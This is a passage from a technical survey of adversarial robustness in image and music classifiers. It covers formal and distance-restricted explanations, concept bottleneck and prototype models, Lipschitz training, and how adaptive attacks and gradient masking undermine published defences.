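Applying the same procedure to the two counterexamples gives back the two explanations. To make an adversarial example from a particular sign, an attacker picks the counterexample that requires the least change and leaves everything else unchanged. For a sign with all three attributes, changing the colour is enough. If the attacker can't change the colour, they have to change both the shape and the lettering.

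Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated the duality on small networks that distinguish handwritten fives from sixes. They made every pixel black or white and allowed changes only within a patch of 20 pixels in a picture of a five. Every explanation was a single black pixel. If any one of the 20 is black, the network predicts "5" whatever the other 19 are, and the only counterexample makes all 20 white. These explanations are provably correct, but a person would learn little from any one. They also hold only while everything outside the patch stays the same.

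The restriction to a patch was necessary because there can be exponentially many explanations and counterexamples, and because each solver query is NP-hard, so no known method answers all such queries quickly.

### Changes that the guarantee does not cover

The explanation {red, octagonal} protects against every attack on the lettering, even one that paints over it completely, but gives no protection if the attacker changes the colour or the shape. Like KEMLP's guarantees, this one concerns attributes rather than pixels, so it depends on detectors that an attacker may be able to fool.

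One can instead treat each pixel as a feature. An explanation is then a set of pixels whose exact values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other pixels are. This covers attacks that change only the other pixels, for example with a sticker. But an ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel slightly, including those in the explanation. Changing one of those by a single brightness step voids the guarantee, even if the picture looks the same.

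The unrestricted definition is also stricter than robustness to small perturbations requires. It allows the remaining pixels to take any values, including ones that form a picture of a different sign, so an explanation may need far more pixels than it would if the others could change only slightly.

### Distance-restricted explanations

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) connects explanations with perturbation budgets. A distance-restricted explanation is a minimal set $X$ of features such that

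$$\big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big) \;\text{ and }\; \|x-v\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=c .$$

The features outside $X$ may change, but only within the budget. If $X$ is empty, the first condition disappears and the formula requires only that no perturbation within the budget changes the class. A classifier is therefore robust at an image exactly when the empty set is a distance-restricted explanation. If the explanation is not empty, an adversarial example exists within the budget.

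In a simple example, a linear classifier with four input pixels gives the right class a lead of 1.1 over the only other class. The pixels affect this lead with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, so an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can reduce it by at most $5\varepsilon$, $3\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ through the respective pixels.

| Budget ε | Largest reduction from each pixel | Minimal sets of pixels an attacker must change | Minimal explanations |
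|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | None, no attack succeeds | The empty set |
| 0.2 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} | {1} and {2, 3, 4} |
| 0.4 | 2.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 | {1}, {2} | {1, 2} |

The third column lists contrastive explanations, which are sets of features that must change to produce another class. Every explanation in the last column shares at least one pixel with every set in the third, so the duality also holds within a budget. Therefore, if an attacker can't change the pixels in a distance-restricted explanation, every attack within the budget fails.

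*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) gives algorithms for finding contrastive explanations, including the smallest ones, when the size of the changes is limited. Without that limit, the number of features in the smallest contrastive explanation equals the ℓ0 distance to the nearest adversarial example. This follows from a result in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, by Izza and Marques-Silva (2023).

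Any tool that can decide whether an adversarial example exists can also compute these explanations. The basic algorithm starts with all features fixed. It frees one at a time and asks the tool for an adversarial example that changes only the free features. If there is one, the algorithm fixes the feature again. For the stop sign, with no budget, it goes as follows:

1. Freeing the colour allows a counterexample, so the colour stays in the explanation.
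2. Freeing the shape does not, because the sign is still red and labelled, so the shape stays free.
3. Freeing the lettering as well allows a red sign that is neither octagonal nor labelled, so the lettering stays in.

The result is {red, labelled}. If the algorithm had tested the lettering before the shape, it would have returned {red, octagonal}. One can't test each feature separately and then free all those that seem irrelevant, because either the shape or the lettering can be freed while the other is fixed, but not both at once.

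PGD can't replace the verifier in this algorithm. If PGD misses an adversarial example, the algorithm frees a pixel that it should have kept, and the explanation loses its guarantee. When the verifier runs out of time without a result, the algorithm keeps the pixel, so the explanation may be larger than necessary but its guarantee still holds.

### What the guarantees cost

The basic algorithm needs one query per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image if each pixel is a feature. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) concludes that computing a distance-restricted explanation is as hard as deciding robustness, apart from the number of queries. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) reduces that number with VERIX+, a method that tries to free many pixels at once and splits the group in half if that fails.

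Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, replace most of the exact queries with cheaper bounds. For each wrong class $i$, their program computes a linear function that is at least as large as $f_i(x')-f_c(x')$ for every permitted $x'$. Let $b_i$ be the value of this function at the original image and $W_{ij}$ its weight for pixel $j$. Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, the program can safely free a set $A$ of pixels together if

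$$b_i + \varepsilon \sum_{j\in A} |W_{ij}| \;\le\; 0 \quad \text{for every wrong class } i .$$

The sum has the same form as the first-order bound for an attacker who can change only some pixels, but the sum is a valid bound throughout the permitted region. If $A$ can include every pixel, the program has proved that the network is robust at this image.

When the linear bounds are too loose, $b_i$ is positive and the program can't free any pixels. FAME therefore first limits how many pixels may vary at once, which tightens the bounds. After freeing one group, it recomputes the bounds and searches for more pixels to free. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the time to compute one on an Apple M2 Pro processor.

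| Network | VERIX+ | FAME alone | FAME followed by VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.16 in 13.87 s | 225.14 in 8.78 s | 224.41 in 13.72 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.78 in 56.72 s | 122.09 in 5.6 s | 113.53 in 33.75 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.42 in 56.18 s | 332.74 in 5.26 s | 332.66 in 9.26 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.28 in 185.03 s | 322.42 in 7.42 s | 322.42 in 138.12 s |

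FAME on its own is up to 25 times as fast as VERIX+. Its explanations have the same guarantee, though they may include a few unnecessary features. Boumazouza and colleagues say that FAME's explanations are consistently smaller, but VERIX+ on its own found smaller ones for the fully connected GTSRB network.

These averages include only images on which the network is not robust, so each image has both a formal explanation and an adversarial example within the budget. For the convolutional MNIST network, an attacker can succeed when free to change every pixel, but not when the pixels in the explanation, about a seventh of the image, are held fixed. The budgets were also small, at 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. The GTSRB budget is less than a third of the usual 8/255.

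The largest network in the study is ResNet-2B, a small residual network for CIFAR-10 from a verification competition. Boumazouza and colleagues believe theirs are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture, and they describe exact methods as intractable at this scale. ResNet-2B is still much smaller than the ResNet-18 that many rule-based defences use. The bounds become looser as networks get deeper, so an explanation may contain most of the image.

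A guarantee for one photograph doesn't extend to the next. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that no classifier with continuous inputs and at least two predicted classes is robust everywhere. If a stop sign is gradually blended into a speed-limit sign, the classifier's label must change somewhere along the way, and however small the allowed perturbation, an image close enough to that point has an adversarial example. In 2023 they concluded that attempts to certify robustness are futile, but in the 2025 conference version they say only that such attempts can be ineffective. The earlier conclusion goes too far, because a proof for one photograph remains valid for that photograph, and a person might also be unsure how to label a half-blended sign.

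### Checking extracted rules and training on them

A formal method can test a heuristic explanation such as a saliency map. It fixes the pixels that the map marks as important and uses a verifier to check whether changing the others can alter the prediction. If so, the map has left out something the network relies on. If not, the method can then remove any marked pixels that are unnecessary. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* proposes using formal explanations to benchmark heuristic ones in this way.

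To check a rule from Geng and colleagues, a verifier would instead have to search for an image that satisfies the rule's neuron thresholds but that the network assigns to another class. This might be possible for one of their networks, a fully connected MNIST classifier, because it comes from a verification benchmark. The rules extracted from that network reached a test accuracy of 89.38%, compared with 97.64% for the network itself. Accuracy fell to 83.44% in a version of the rules that also described each neuron by matching patterns of pixels.

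Extracted rules might also serve as a training signal. One could retrain a network to follow its own rules more closely, then test it with adversarial attacks. Geng and colleagues, Ignatiev and colleagues, and Boumazouza and colleagues all explain finished networks without retraining them this way, so their results don't show whether it would improve adversarial accuracy. It might not, because an extracted rule describes what the network already relies on, which may include the sky behind the sign, and training on the rule could strengthen that reliance. A person would have to remove the bad rules first, and any benefit might then come from that person's knowledge.

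A more direct training goal is to make distance-restricted explanations smaller. If fewer pixels have to stay fixed, an attacker needs access to more specific parts of the image. But at its limit, this goal requires an empty explanation at every training image, which means the network must be robust within the budget at each one. Adversarial training already aims for this without using explanations.

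## Classifiers that are interpretable by design

A rule extracted from a trained network may leave out something the network relies on. Some designers avoid this by building classifiers whose predictions are based only on evidence a person can interpret. A concept bottleneck first predicts human-readable concepts, such as "red" and "octagonal", and derives the class from those predictions alone. A prototype classifier compares the input with learned examples and picks the class of the closest one.

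NeuroShield predicts attributes too, but its class output doesn't depend on them. A concept bottleneck model computes the class only from its concept scores, so an attacker has to change those scores to change the class.

### Moving the concept scores

Let $g_k(x)$ be the score for concept $k$, usually between 0 and 1. The last step is often linear:

$$f_c(x) = \sum_k w_{ck}\, g_k(x) + b_c .$$

A person can read this step, but an ordinary deep network computes $g_k(x)$ from the pixels. The lead of the right class $s$ over another class $t$ has the gradient

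$$\nabla_x (f_s - f_t) = \sum_k (w_{sk}-w_{tk})\,\nabla_x g_k(x),$$

which PGD can follow without modification. To first order, an ℓ∞ attack lowers the lead by at most $\varepsilon \sum_k |w_{sk}-w_{tk}|\,\|\nabla_x g_k\|_1$. The bottleneck makes the answer more robust only if this sum is small compared with the lead, and nothing in the design ensures that.

The concepts and the answer also don't have to change together. Suppose the score for "stop" is octagonal + lettering and the score for "speed limit" is 3 × round. A person reading the explanation counts a concept as present if its score is at least 0.5.

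| Image | Octagonal | Lettering | Round | "Stop" | "Speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| First attack | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Second attack | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 1.35 |

The first attack removes the lettering from the explanation but leaves the classifier's answer correct. The second changes the answer to "speed limit", although the explanation still lists an octagon with lettering.

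Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, carried out the first kind of attack on models for handwritten digits, photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts (CUB), and knee X-rays with ten medical concepts. Their erasure attack tries to remove a concept without changing the prediction. The table gives the share of targeted concepts that the attack removed or, for the X-rays, changed by a large amount. Joint training learns concepts and classes together, sequential training learns the concepts first and then freezes them, and hybrid training learns the concepts first and later trains everything.

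| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with attacked images | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with attacked images | 18% | 23% | 1% |

An ordinary attack that ignored the concept scores removed at most 4% of the concepts, so a standard robustness test would have missed this weakness. A second attack added false concepts. On the bird photographs, it added about one false concept for every three the model had originally detected, and over 90% of the original concepts remained.

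The last two rows come from adversarial training, which used PGD to search for images that the concept network gets wrong. This training made the concepts much harder to erase, but the gain again comes from training on attacked images. These attacks also hold the answer fixed, so they don't measure how hard the answer is to change.

Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, carried out the second kind of attack. They ran PGD against the class, and whenever a concept prediction came close to flipping, they cancelled or reversed the changes to the pixels responsible. An attack succeeded if the class changed and every concept prediction stayed the same. Their attack succeeded on 57.4% of the bird images, compared with 16.2% for plain PGD. But the bottleneck had learned the bird concepts badly, with 15 or more mistakes on about half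 the images, so many of the unchanged concept predictions were wrong to begin with. On two sets of synthetic shapes, where it had learned the concepts properly, the attack succeeded on 35.5% and 26.6% of images, compared with 31.4% and 22.5% for plain PGD.

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before the last step would rule out this second attack, since the class could then change only if a concept did. Rounding also blocks the gradient, so anyone testing such a model would have to attack the concept scores directly. But rounding would not stop an attack that changes the concepts and the class together, and neither study counts how often that happens.

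Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, measures how far the concept scores must move before the class changes, and trains the model to increase that distance. The abstract reports an increase from 0.46 to over 4,200 with accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but in the results, accuracy at that setting is 61.6%, compared with 72.2% without the defence. The reported distance is also implausible, because the model has 312 concept scores between 0 and 1, so no two sets of scores can be more than $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart. Even a real increase would be little evidence of robustness to attacks on pixels unless something also limited how far a small change in the pixels can move the scores.

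### Black-box and bottleneck models for music

The direct attacks show that the explanations are fragile, but a bottleneck might still make the classifier's predictions more robust. *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2024) reports that image classifiers with a bottleneck, particularly those trained sequentially, are more robust than standard convolutional networks. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) tests the same idea on music.

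Hoedt and colleagues trained models to predict eight ratings of film music, five for emotions such as anger and tenderness and three for valence, energy and tension. The interpretable model first predicts seven features that musicians can judge, including melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and computes the ratings from them with a linear layer. One black-box model predicts the ratings directly. A second has the same seven-number bottleneck as the interpretable model but is trained without labels for the features, so comparing it with the interpretable model separates the effect of the labels from that of the architecture. Hoedt and colleagues also trained both black-box models on attacked inputs in every fifth epoch.

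The attack was the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start. It changed each spectrogram value by up to 0.001, for up to 1,000 steps, to make the predicted ratings as wrong as possible. The table gives each model's correlation with the human ratings on clean music, averaged over ten training runs. Hoedt and colleagues show the losses under attack as box plots, so the last column describes them in words.

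| Model | Correlation on clean music | Increase in error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.73 | Largest, with wide variation between runs |
| Black box with an unlabelled bottleneck | 0.70 | Largest, with wide variation between runs |
| Black box, adversarially trained | 0.67 | Much smaller |
| Unlabelled bottleneck, adversarially trained | 0.66 | Much smaller |
| Interpretable bottleneck | 0.67 | Similar to the adversarially trained models |

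The mean absolute error on clean music was 0.10 or 0.11 for every model. Measured by correlation, the interpretable model lost as much clean performance as the adversarially trained ones, so its advantage over them is that it takes less compute to train. In preliminary tests, adversarial training made the interpretable model even more robust but further reduced its performance on clean data.

The differences between the interpretable model and both black boxes were statistically significant. But the tests have 359 degrees of freedom, which suggests that Hoedt and colleagues counted each of about 36 test excerpts ten times, once per training run, and treated the results as independent. The interpretable model also had far more data, since its feature labels came from 5,000 music snippets, while the black boxes learned from about 290 excerpts. Showing that readable features make the difference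 would require training a black box on the same 5,000 snippets with labels that mean nothing to a musician.

The attack settings raise another doubt. The step size was 0.002, twice the budget, so any value the attack changes lands at one end of its permitted range, never in between. An attack with smaller steps might find more damaging perturbations for any of the models.

Hoedt and colleagues did not adapt the attack to the concept layer. This matters little for the emotion ratings, because the gradient passes through a linear layer unhindered. But it means nobody knows whether the seven features stayed correct. The results of Sinha and colleagues suggest that an attacker who targeted the features could change them without changing the ratings much.

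The study is also only indirect evidence about classification. It measures the increase in error, which shows how far the ratings move, but a classifier fails when its scores move enough for another class to overtake the winning one.

### Why bottleneck studies disagree

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable but Fragile?* that the conflicting findings come from different kinds of perturbation. They used an image generator controlled by a list of readable attributes, which can be switched on or off, and by a vector of numbers that varies the image continuously. They then compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck built on the same network.

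The bottleneck was more robust than the ordinary network to AutoPGD attacks on the continuous vector, but less robust to attacks on the attributes. It also changed its answer more often than the ordinary network when generated birds were randomly altered. This held at every strength tested, but only the difference for five switched attributes remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

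The attribute results call for caution because a bird that differs in five attributes may belong to another species. A model that changes its answer may then be right, but Zhang and colleagues treat the answer for the original image as correct. They also write that their tests don't replace attacks on pixels. Their results still explain how Rasheed and colleagues, who measured the answers, could find bottlenecks more robust while Sinha and colleagues, who measured the concepts, found them easy to attack.

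### Distances to prototypes

A prototype classifier explains a prediction by pointing to an example, as in "this is a stop sign because it is closest to this stop sign". Comparing raw pixels works badly for photographs, so most such classifiers use a deep network $\phi$ to turn each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure distances between embeddings. An attacker can use PGD on $\phi$ to move an image's embedding away from the right prototype and towards a wrong one. An attacker who can interfere with the model can also manipulate the prototypes. *Birds look like cars* (2025) examines this threat and argues that concept bottlenecks resist it better because their training ties each concept to a label.

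Limiting how far $\phi$ can move an embedding also limits the attack. The network is $L$-Lipschitz if a change $\delta$ in the image moves the embedding by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. Let $D_w(x) = \|\phi(x)-\phi(w)\|_2$ be the distance from the image to a prototype $w$. By the triangle inequality,

$$|D_w(x+\delta) - D_w(x)| \;\le\; \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The distance to the closest right prototype, $D_+$, can thus grow by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, and the distance to the closest wrong one, $D_-$, can shrink by at most the same amount. The prediction can't change as long as

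$$\|\delta\|_2 \;<\; \frac{D_- - D_+}{2L}.$$

For example, if the right prototype is at a distance of 1.0 and the closest wrong one is at 1.6, no perturbation shorter than 0.6 succeeds when $L = 0.5$. When $L = 5$, the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than 0.06. A small $L$ alone does not strengthen the guarantee, because shrinking every embedding reduces $L$ and both distances by the same factor.

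If the classifier compares pixels directly, $L$ is 1 and the guarantee is proven. In 2022, Voráček and Hein built provably robust prototype classifiers, one of which reached 40.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. That figure is for perturbations bounded by a perceptual distance instead of a pixel norm, so it isn't comparable with those on RobustBench.

### Training with a Lipschitz constraint

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, try to recover the guarantee for deep embeddings. For each training image $x_i$ they add random Gaussian noise to get a neighbour $y_i$, and penalise the network if the two embeddings are too far apart:

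$$L_{\text{Lip}} = \sum_i \Big[\,\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(y_i)\|_2^2 - L^2\|x_i-y_i\|_2^2\,\Big]_+ ,$$

where the bracket counts only positive values. This needs one extra forward pass per batch, much less than adversarial training. They chose $L = 0.032$.

Testing random neighbours can greatly underestimate the stretch an attacker could find. If $\phi$ were linear and sensitive to only one of $d$ directions, the typical stretch measured with random noise would be about $\sqrt d$ times too small, because the noise would mostly miss that direction. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, so the average stretch of 0.081 that Khan and colleagues measured is consistent with a worst case of about 4.5. Even with random neighbours, 95% of the sampled pairs on CIFAR-10 and 25% on MNIST broke the constraint. Khan and colleagues therefore call the robustness of their models empirical and don't claim a certificate.

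Like the Jacobian penalty that Noack and colleagues tested, this one contains no human knowledge about evidence.

The experiments test two embedding networks, one with the constraint and one without, each with three kinds of final layer: an ordinary linear layer, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which seeks a wide gap between classes, and prototypes with one image per class. All three use the same frozen embedding. The attacks are FGSM, PGD with 20 or 40 steps and one random start, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that flips the label. Khan and colleagues leave AutoAttack for future work.

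On MNIST, the prototype model without the constraint fell to nearly zero accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, as did the other unconstrained models. With the constraint, it kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD and about 81% under FGSM at the same budget, so it looks much more robust when tested only with the one-step attack. The study has no adversarially trained model for comparison, but ordinary PGD adversarial training has reached about 89% on MNIST at the larger budget of 0.30.

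The table gives clean accuracy and the average ℓ2 change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed. Each cell shows the figure without the constraint, then the figure with it. Imagenette is a set of photographs in ten ImageNet classes.

| Data and final layer | Clean accuracy | Average ℓ2 change needed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 98.24% → 98.36% | 0.91 → 1.79 |
| MNIST, prototypes | 97.82% → 98.09% | 1.57 → 2.93 |
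| CIFAR-10, prototypes | 79.18% → 76.49% | 0.194 → 0.194 |
| Imagenette, prototypes | 76.40% → 67.19% | 0.387 → 0.414 |

### Prototypes or the constraint

Khan and colleagues conclude that the final layer matters more than the constraint, but their MNIST figures suggest that the two matter about equally. Compared with the unconstrained linear model, prototypes alone multiply the necessary change by 1.7, the constraint alone by 2.0, and both together by 3.2. The PGD results suggest that the constraint matters more, since prototypes without it fail completely at 0.20.

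The constraint helped much less on photographs. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, it brought no gain on CIFAR-10, and the gain on Imagenette was within the variation between runs. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, it helped the prototype model, and the constrained prototype model was the most robust of the six models. Under PGD on Imagenette, the constrained SVM did best at the budgets where accuracy was still substantial. For the linear layer and the SVM, the paper's results section reports clear gains from the constraint on both photograph datasets at small budgets, but its discussion limits those gains to MNIST.

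Prototypes gave a more consistent advantage over linear layers, but robustness was still low. The average change needed to fool the classifier was 0.194, so at most 39% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images can withstand the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, since a larger share would raise the average. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Ganz and colleagues classifies 60.82% of images correctly at that budget, though it is a larger network.

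Khan and colleagues also report a mistake in their early experiments. They had included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was designed to increase, so the attack was partly optimizing a quantity that doesn't affect the prediction. This made the model look much more robust than it was, and they warn other researchers about the mistake. The final experiments use only the classification loss, but that loss still differs between the prototypes and the linear layers, so the attacks may not be equally strong against both.

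It is also unclear whether the advantage of prototypes depends on their being readable. Khan and colleagues keep each prototype as an image so that a person can look at it. The same distance rule would work with prototypes that are arbitrary points in the embedding space and correspond to no image. If a model with such prototypes were just as robust, the advantage would come from the distance rule rather than from readability.

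## Why gains shrink under stronger attacks

Khan and colleagues at first overestimated the robustness of their prototype classifier because their attack partly optimized a quantity that has no effect on the prediction. Tests of rule-based defences often leave the rule out of the attack, even though it affects the outcome. Both flaws make a defence look more robust than it is, because the attack fails for reasons unrelated to robustness.

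### Attacking the answer and the rule together

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call an attack adaptive if someone designed it for one particular defence. Against a rule-based defence, such an attack has to produce a wrong answer and satisfy the rule as well. Let $m(x')$ be the lead of the true class's score over its closest rival, $R(x')$ the extent to which the attacked image $x'$ breaks the rule, and $\tau$ the largest violation the defence accepts. The attacker then solves

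$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\; \big[m(x')\big]_+ + \alpha\,\big[R(x')-\tau\big]_+ ,$$

where the brackets replace negative values with zero and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the rule. Apart from ties, the sum is zero exactly when the answer is wrong and the defence accepts it.

Without the brackets, the attack can select an image that the defence rejects over one that succeeds. Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, and that the attack can reach two images. The first has $m=-6$ and $R=2$, so the network misclassifies it by a wide margin but the defence rejects it. The second has $m=-0.5$ and $R=0.4$, so the attack succeeds. Minimising the plain sum $m+R$ selects the first image, because −4 is lower than −0.1, and the attack fails. With the brackets, the values are 1.5 and 0, so the attack selects the second image. Tramèr and colleagues call objectives like the plain sum inconsistent,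 because even a perfect optimiser may return a failed attack, and they found this problem in many published evaluations.

The rule term depends on the kind of defence. In the table, $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants.

| Defence | Rule term | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency constraint, in training only | None | A wrong answer |
| Saliency map checked by a program | Distance between the map and an acceptable map for $t$ | A wrong answer with a map that fits it |
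| Attribute heads with a consistency check | $-\sum_j \log p_j$ over the attributes of $t$ | Class $t$ together with its attributes |
| Rejection rule | The penalty $\varphi(x')$ | A wrong answer with a penalty below the threshold |
| Factor graph | None, but $m$ is the log-odds of the final answer | Enough votes for the wrong answer |

When a saliency constraint acts only during training, as in Interpretation Regularization and Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training, ordinary PGD is already the right attack, as long as the gradients are useful.

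A program that checks saliency maps is harder to attack because the maps are made of gradients. The attacker therefore needs second derivatives, and in a ReLU network the second derivatives of the scores are zero almost everywhere. A naive attack would get no guidance from the rule term, so it may fail even if adversarial examples that satisfy the rule exist. An attacker can instead search on a smooth copy of the network and test the result on the real one. On traffic signs, *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) uses 40 steps of PGD to change the label and a separate 50-step attack on the 100 most important pixels of the explanation. Separate attacks can't show whether an attacker could change the label and still present an acceptable explanation.

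With attribute heads, the attacker may not need a separate term for each attribute. Tramèr and colleagues had success against many detectors by taking a real image $x_t$ of another class and imitating its internal representation $h$:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\; \|h(x')-h(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

NeuroShield computes all its outputs from the same 512 numbers. If an attack altered a stop sign image so that these numbers matched those of a speed-limit sign, the image would pass every check on the outputs. Tramèr and colleagues note that such matching is difficult with adversarially trained networks, so the PGD-trained version of NeuroShield might resist it. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues report no attack of this kind.

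An attacker may also have very few attributes to change. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) describes every GTSRB class by its colour, shape, symbol and text, and finds classes that differ in only one of the four. If every pair of classes differs in at least $d$ attributes, choosing the class with the closest description corrects up to

$$\left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

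wrong attributes. For GTSRB, $d=1$ and the result is zero. To tolerate one wrong attribute, the researchers had to build a smaller dataset with $d=3$ and only two classes. One class combines eight different speed limits, and the other is the priority-road sign. The rules can then correct a faked attribute, but a car would no longer know whether the limit is 30 or 120.

Against a factor graph such as KEMLP, the attacker replaces each model's yes-or-no vote with its confidence and follows the gradient of the final log-odds. Tramèr and colleagues recommend looking for the few components whose failure defeats the whole defence. In the earlier speed-limit example, those are the main model and the octagon detector.

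### Gradient masking and its signs

A gradient-based attack needs useful gradients as well as the right objective. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking. A step such as rounding has no useful derivative, randomness inside the defence makes a single gradient unreliable, and very deep or repeated computation can make gradients vanish or explode.

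Athalye and colleagues also give an attack for each case. For a rounding step, the attacker runs the real defence to get its output but computes the gradient as if a smooth function replaced the rounding. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For long computations, a change of variables can avoid the part that disrupts the gradient. Rule-based defences often have yes-or-no steps, such as a threshold on a penalty, a vote or a rounded concept score, so the method for rounding is the most relevant here.

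They list five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- Some accuracy survives an unlimited perturbation budget, even though the attacker could then replace the whole picture.
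- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.

NeuroShield's 25% accuracy under PGD fits the third sign if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the test used a budget of 0.5. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, accuracy under PGD fell towards zero as the budget grew.

The five signs can show that an evaluation is unreliable, but a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of them. Athalye and colleagues write that the signs may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the checklist as sufficient, particularly for defences that add random noise to the network.

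### Small gradients without robustness

Penalties on input gradients need these checks more than most methods do, because they train the network to shrink the gradients that PGD follows. A network can satisfy the penalty by becoming overconfident rather than robust.

Take a linear classifier with two classes. On some image the log-odds of the true class are $z=2$, and the ℓ1 norm of their gradient is 50. An ℓ∞ attacker needs a budget of $2/50=0.04$ to change the answer. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, so its gradient has the norm

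$$\|\nabla_x L\|_1 = \frac{\|\nabla_x z\|_1}{1+e^{z}} = \frac{50}{1+e^{2}} \approx 5.96 .$$

If all the scores are multiplied by 100, the attacker still needs a budget of $200/5000 = 0.04$, so the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the norm of the loss gradient falls to $5000/(1+e^{200})$, or about $7\times10^{-84}$. The usual single-precision arithmetic rounds the factor $e^{-200}$ to zero, so PGD on the cross-entropy has no direction to follow and the image looks robust. This scaling also lowers the classification loss, so only a limit on the weights or on training length discourages it.

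An attack on the lead $m$ would succeed immediately because the gradient of $m$ has grown a hundredfold. Penalizing the gradients of the scores, as Interpretation Regularization does, prevents this shortcut, but the scores can still change sharply at inputs slightly different from the training images.

The better studies of gradient penalties include tests that would expose gradient masking. Finlay and Oberman included a gradient-free attack among their four, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used AutoAttack. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, the penalised networks were vulnerable to white-box attacks, so their gradients were evidently still useful to an attacker. Gradient masking is therefore a possible explanation that should be checked for each network rather than assumed for the method as a whole.

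### Defences that failed in 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on designs that made their gradients useless to attackers. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the original papers' perturbation budgets. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy and two others to 5% and 9%. The last kept 55% on MNIST, although an ideal attack would in principle reduce it to 0%.

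Both defences without this problem used adversarial training. The PGD version by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). A variant that reused attacked images from another network kept 15% at half that budget.

Researchers responded by testing more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then selected thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all with adaptive evaluations, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. They did not choose the thirteen at random, so other defences from those years may have been stronger. Still, an author's claim to have run an adaptive attack is not enough to show that a defence is robust.

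K-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues tested, looked far more robust in its original evaluation than it did under a stronger attack. In each layer, it keeps the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image can switch the network to a different set of active units. The loss therefore has flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, which makes its gradient a poor guide for an attack. The original paper reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this component. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points near each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training alone would have achieved.

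The same pattern appeared in other defences that were said to improve on adversarial training. If a new component keeps the training attack from finding adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist them, and the combined defence is weaker than a simple test indicates or the designer expects. Combining rules with FGSM or PGD training carries the same risk.

Another of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested rejects inputs whose scores change too much under random noise. Its reported detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 71.4%. The researchers noticed that PGD produces examples with unusually high confidence, while attacks that minimise the perturbation produce examples unusually close to the decision boundary. The detector relied on these peculiarities. When the researchers instead optimised examples to match the scores of an ordinary image from another class, detection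 fell to between 10% and 17%. It fell to 0% after they also made the attack robust to the added noise.

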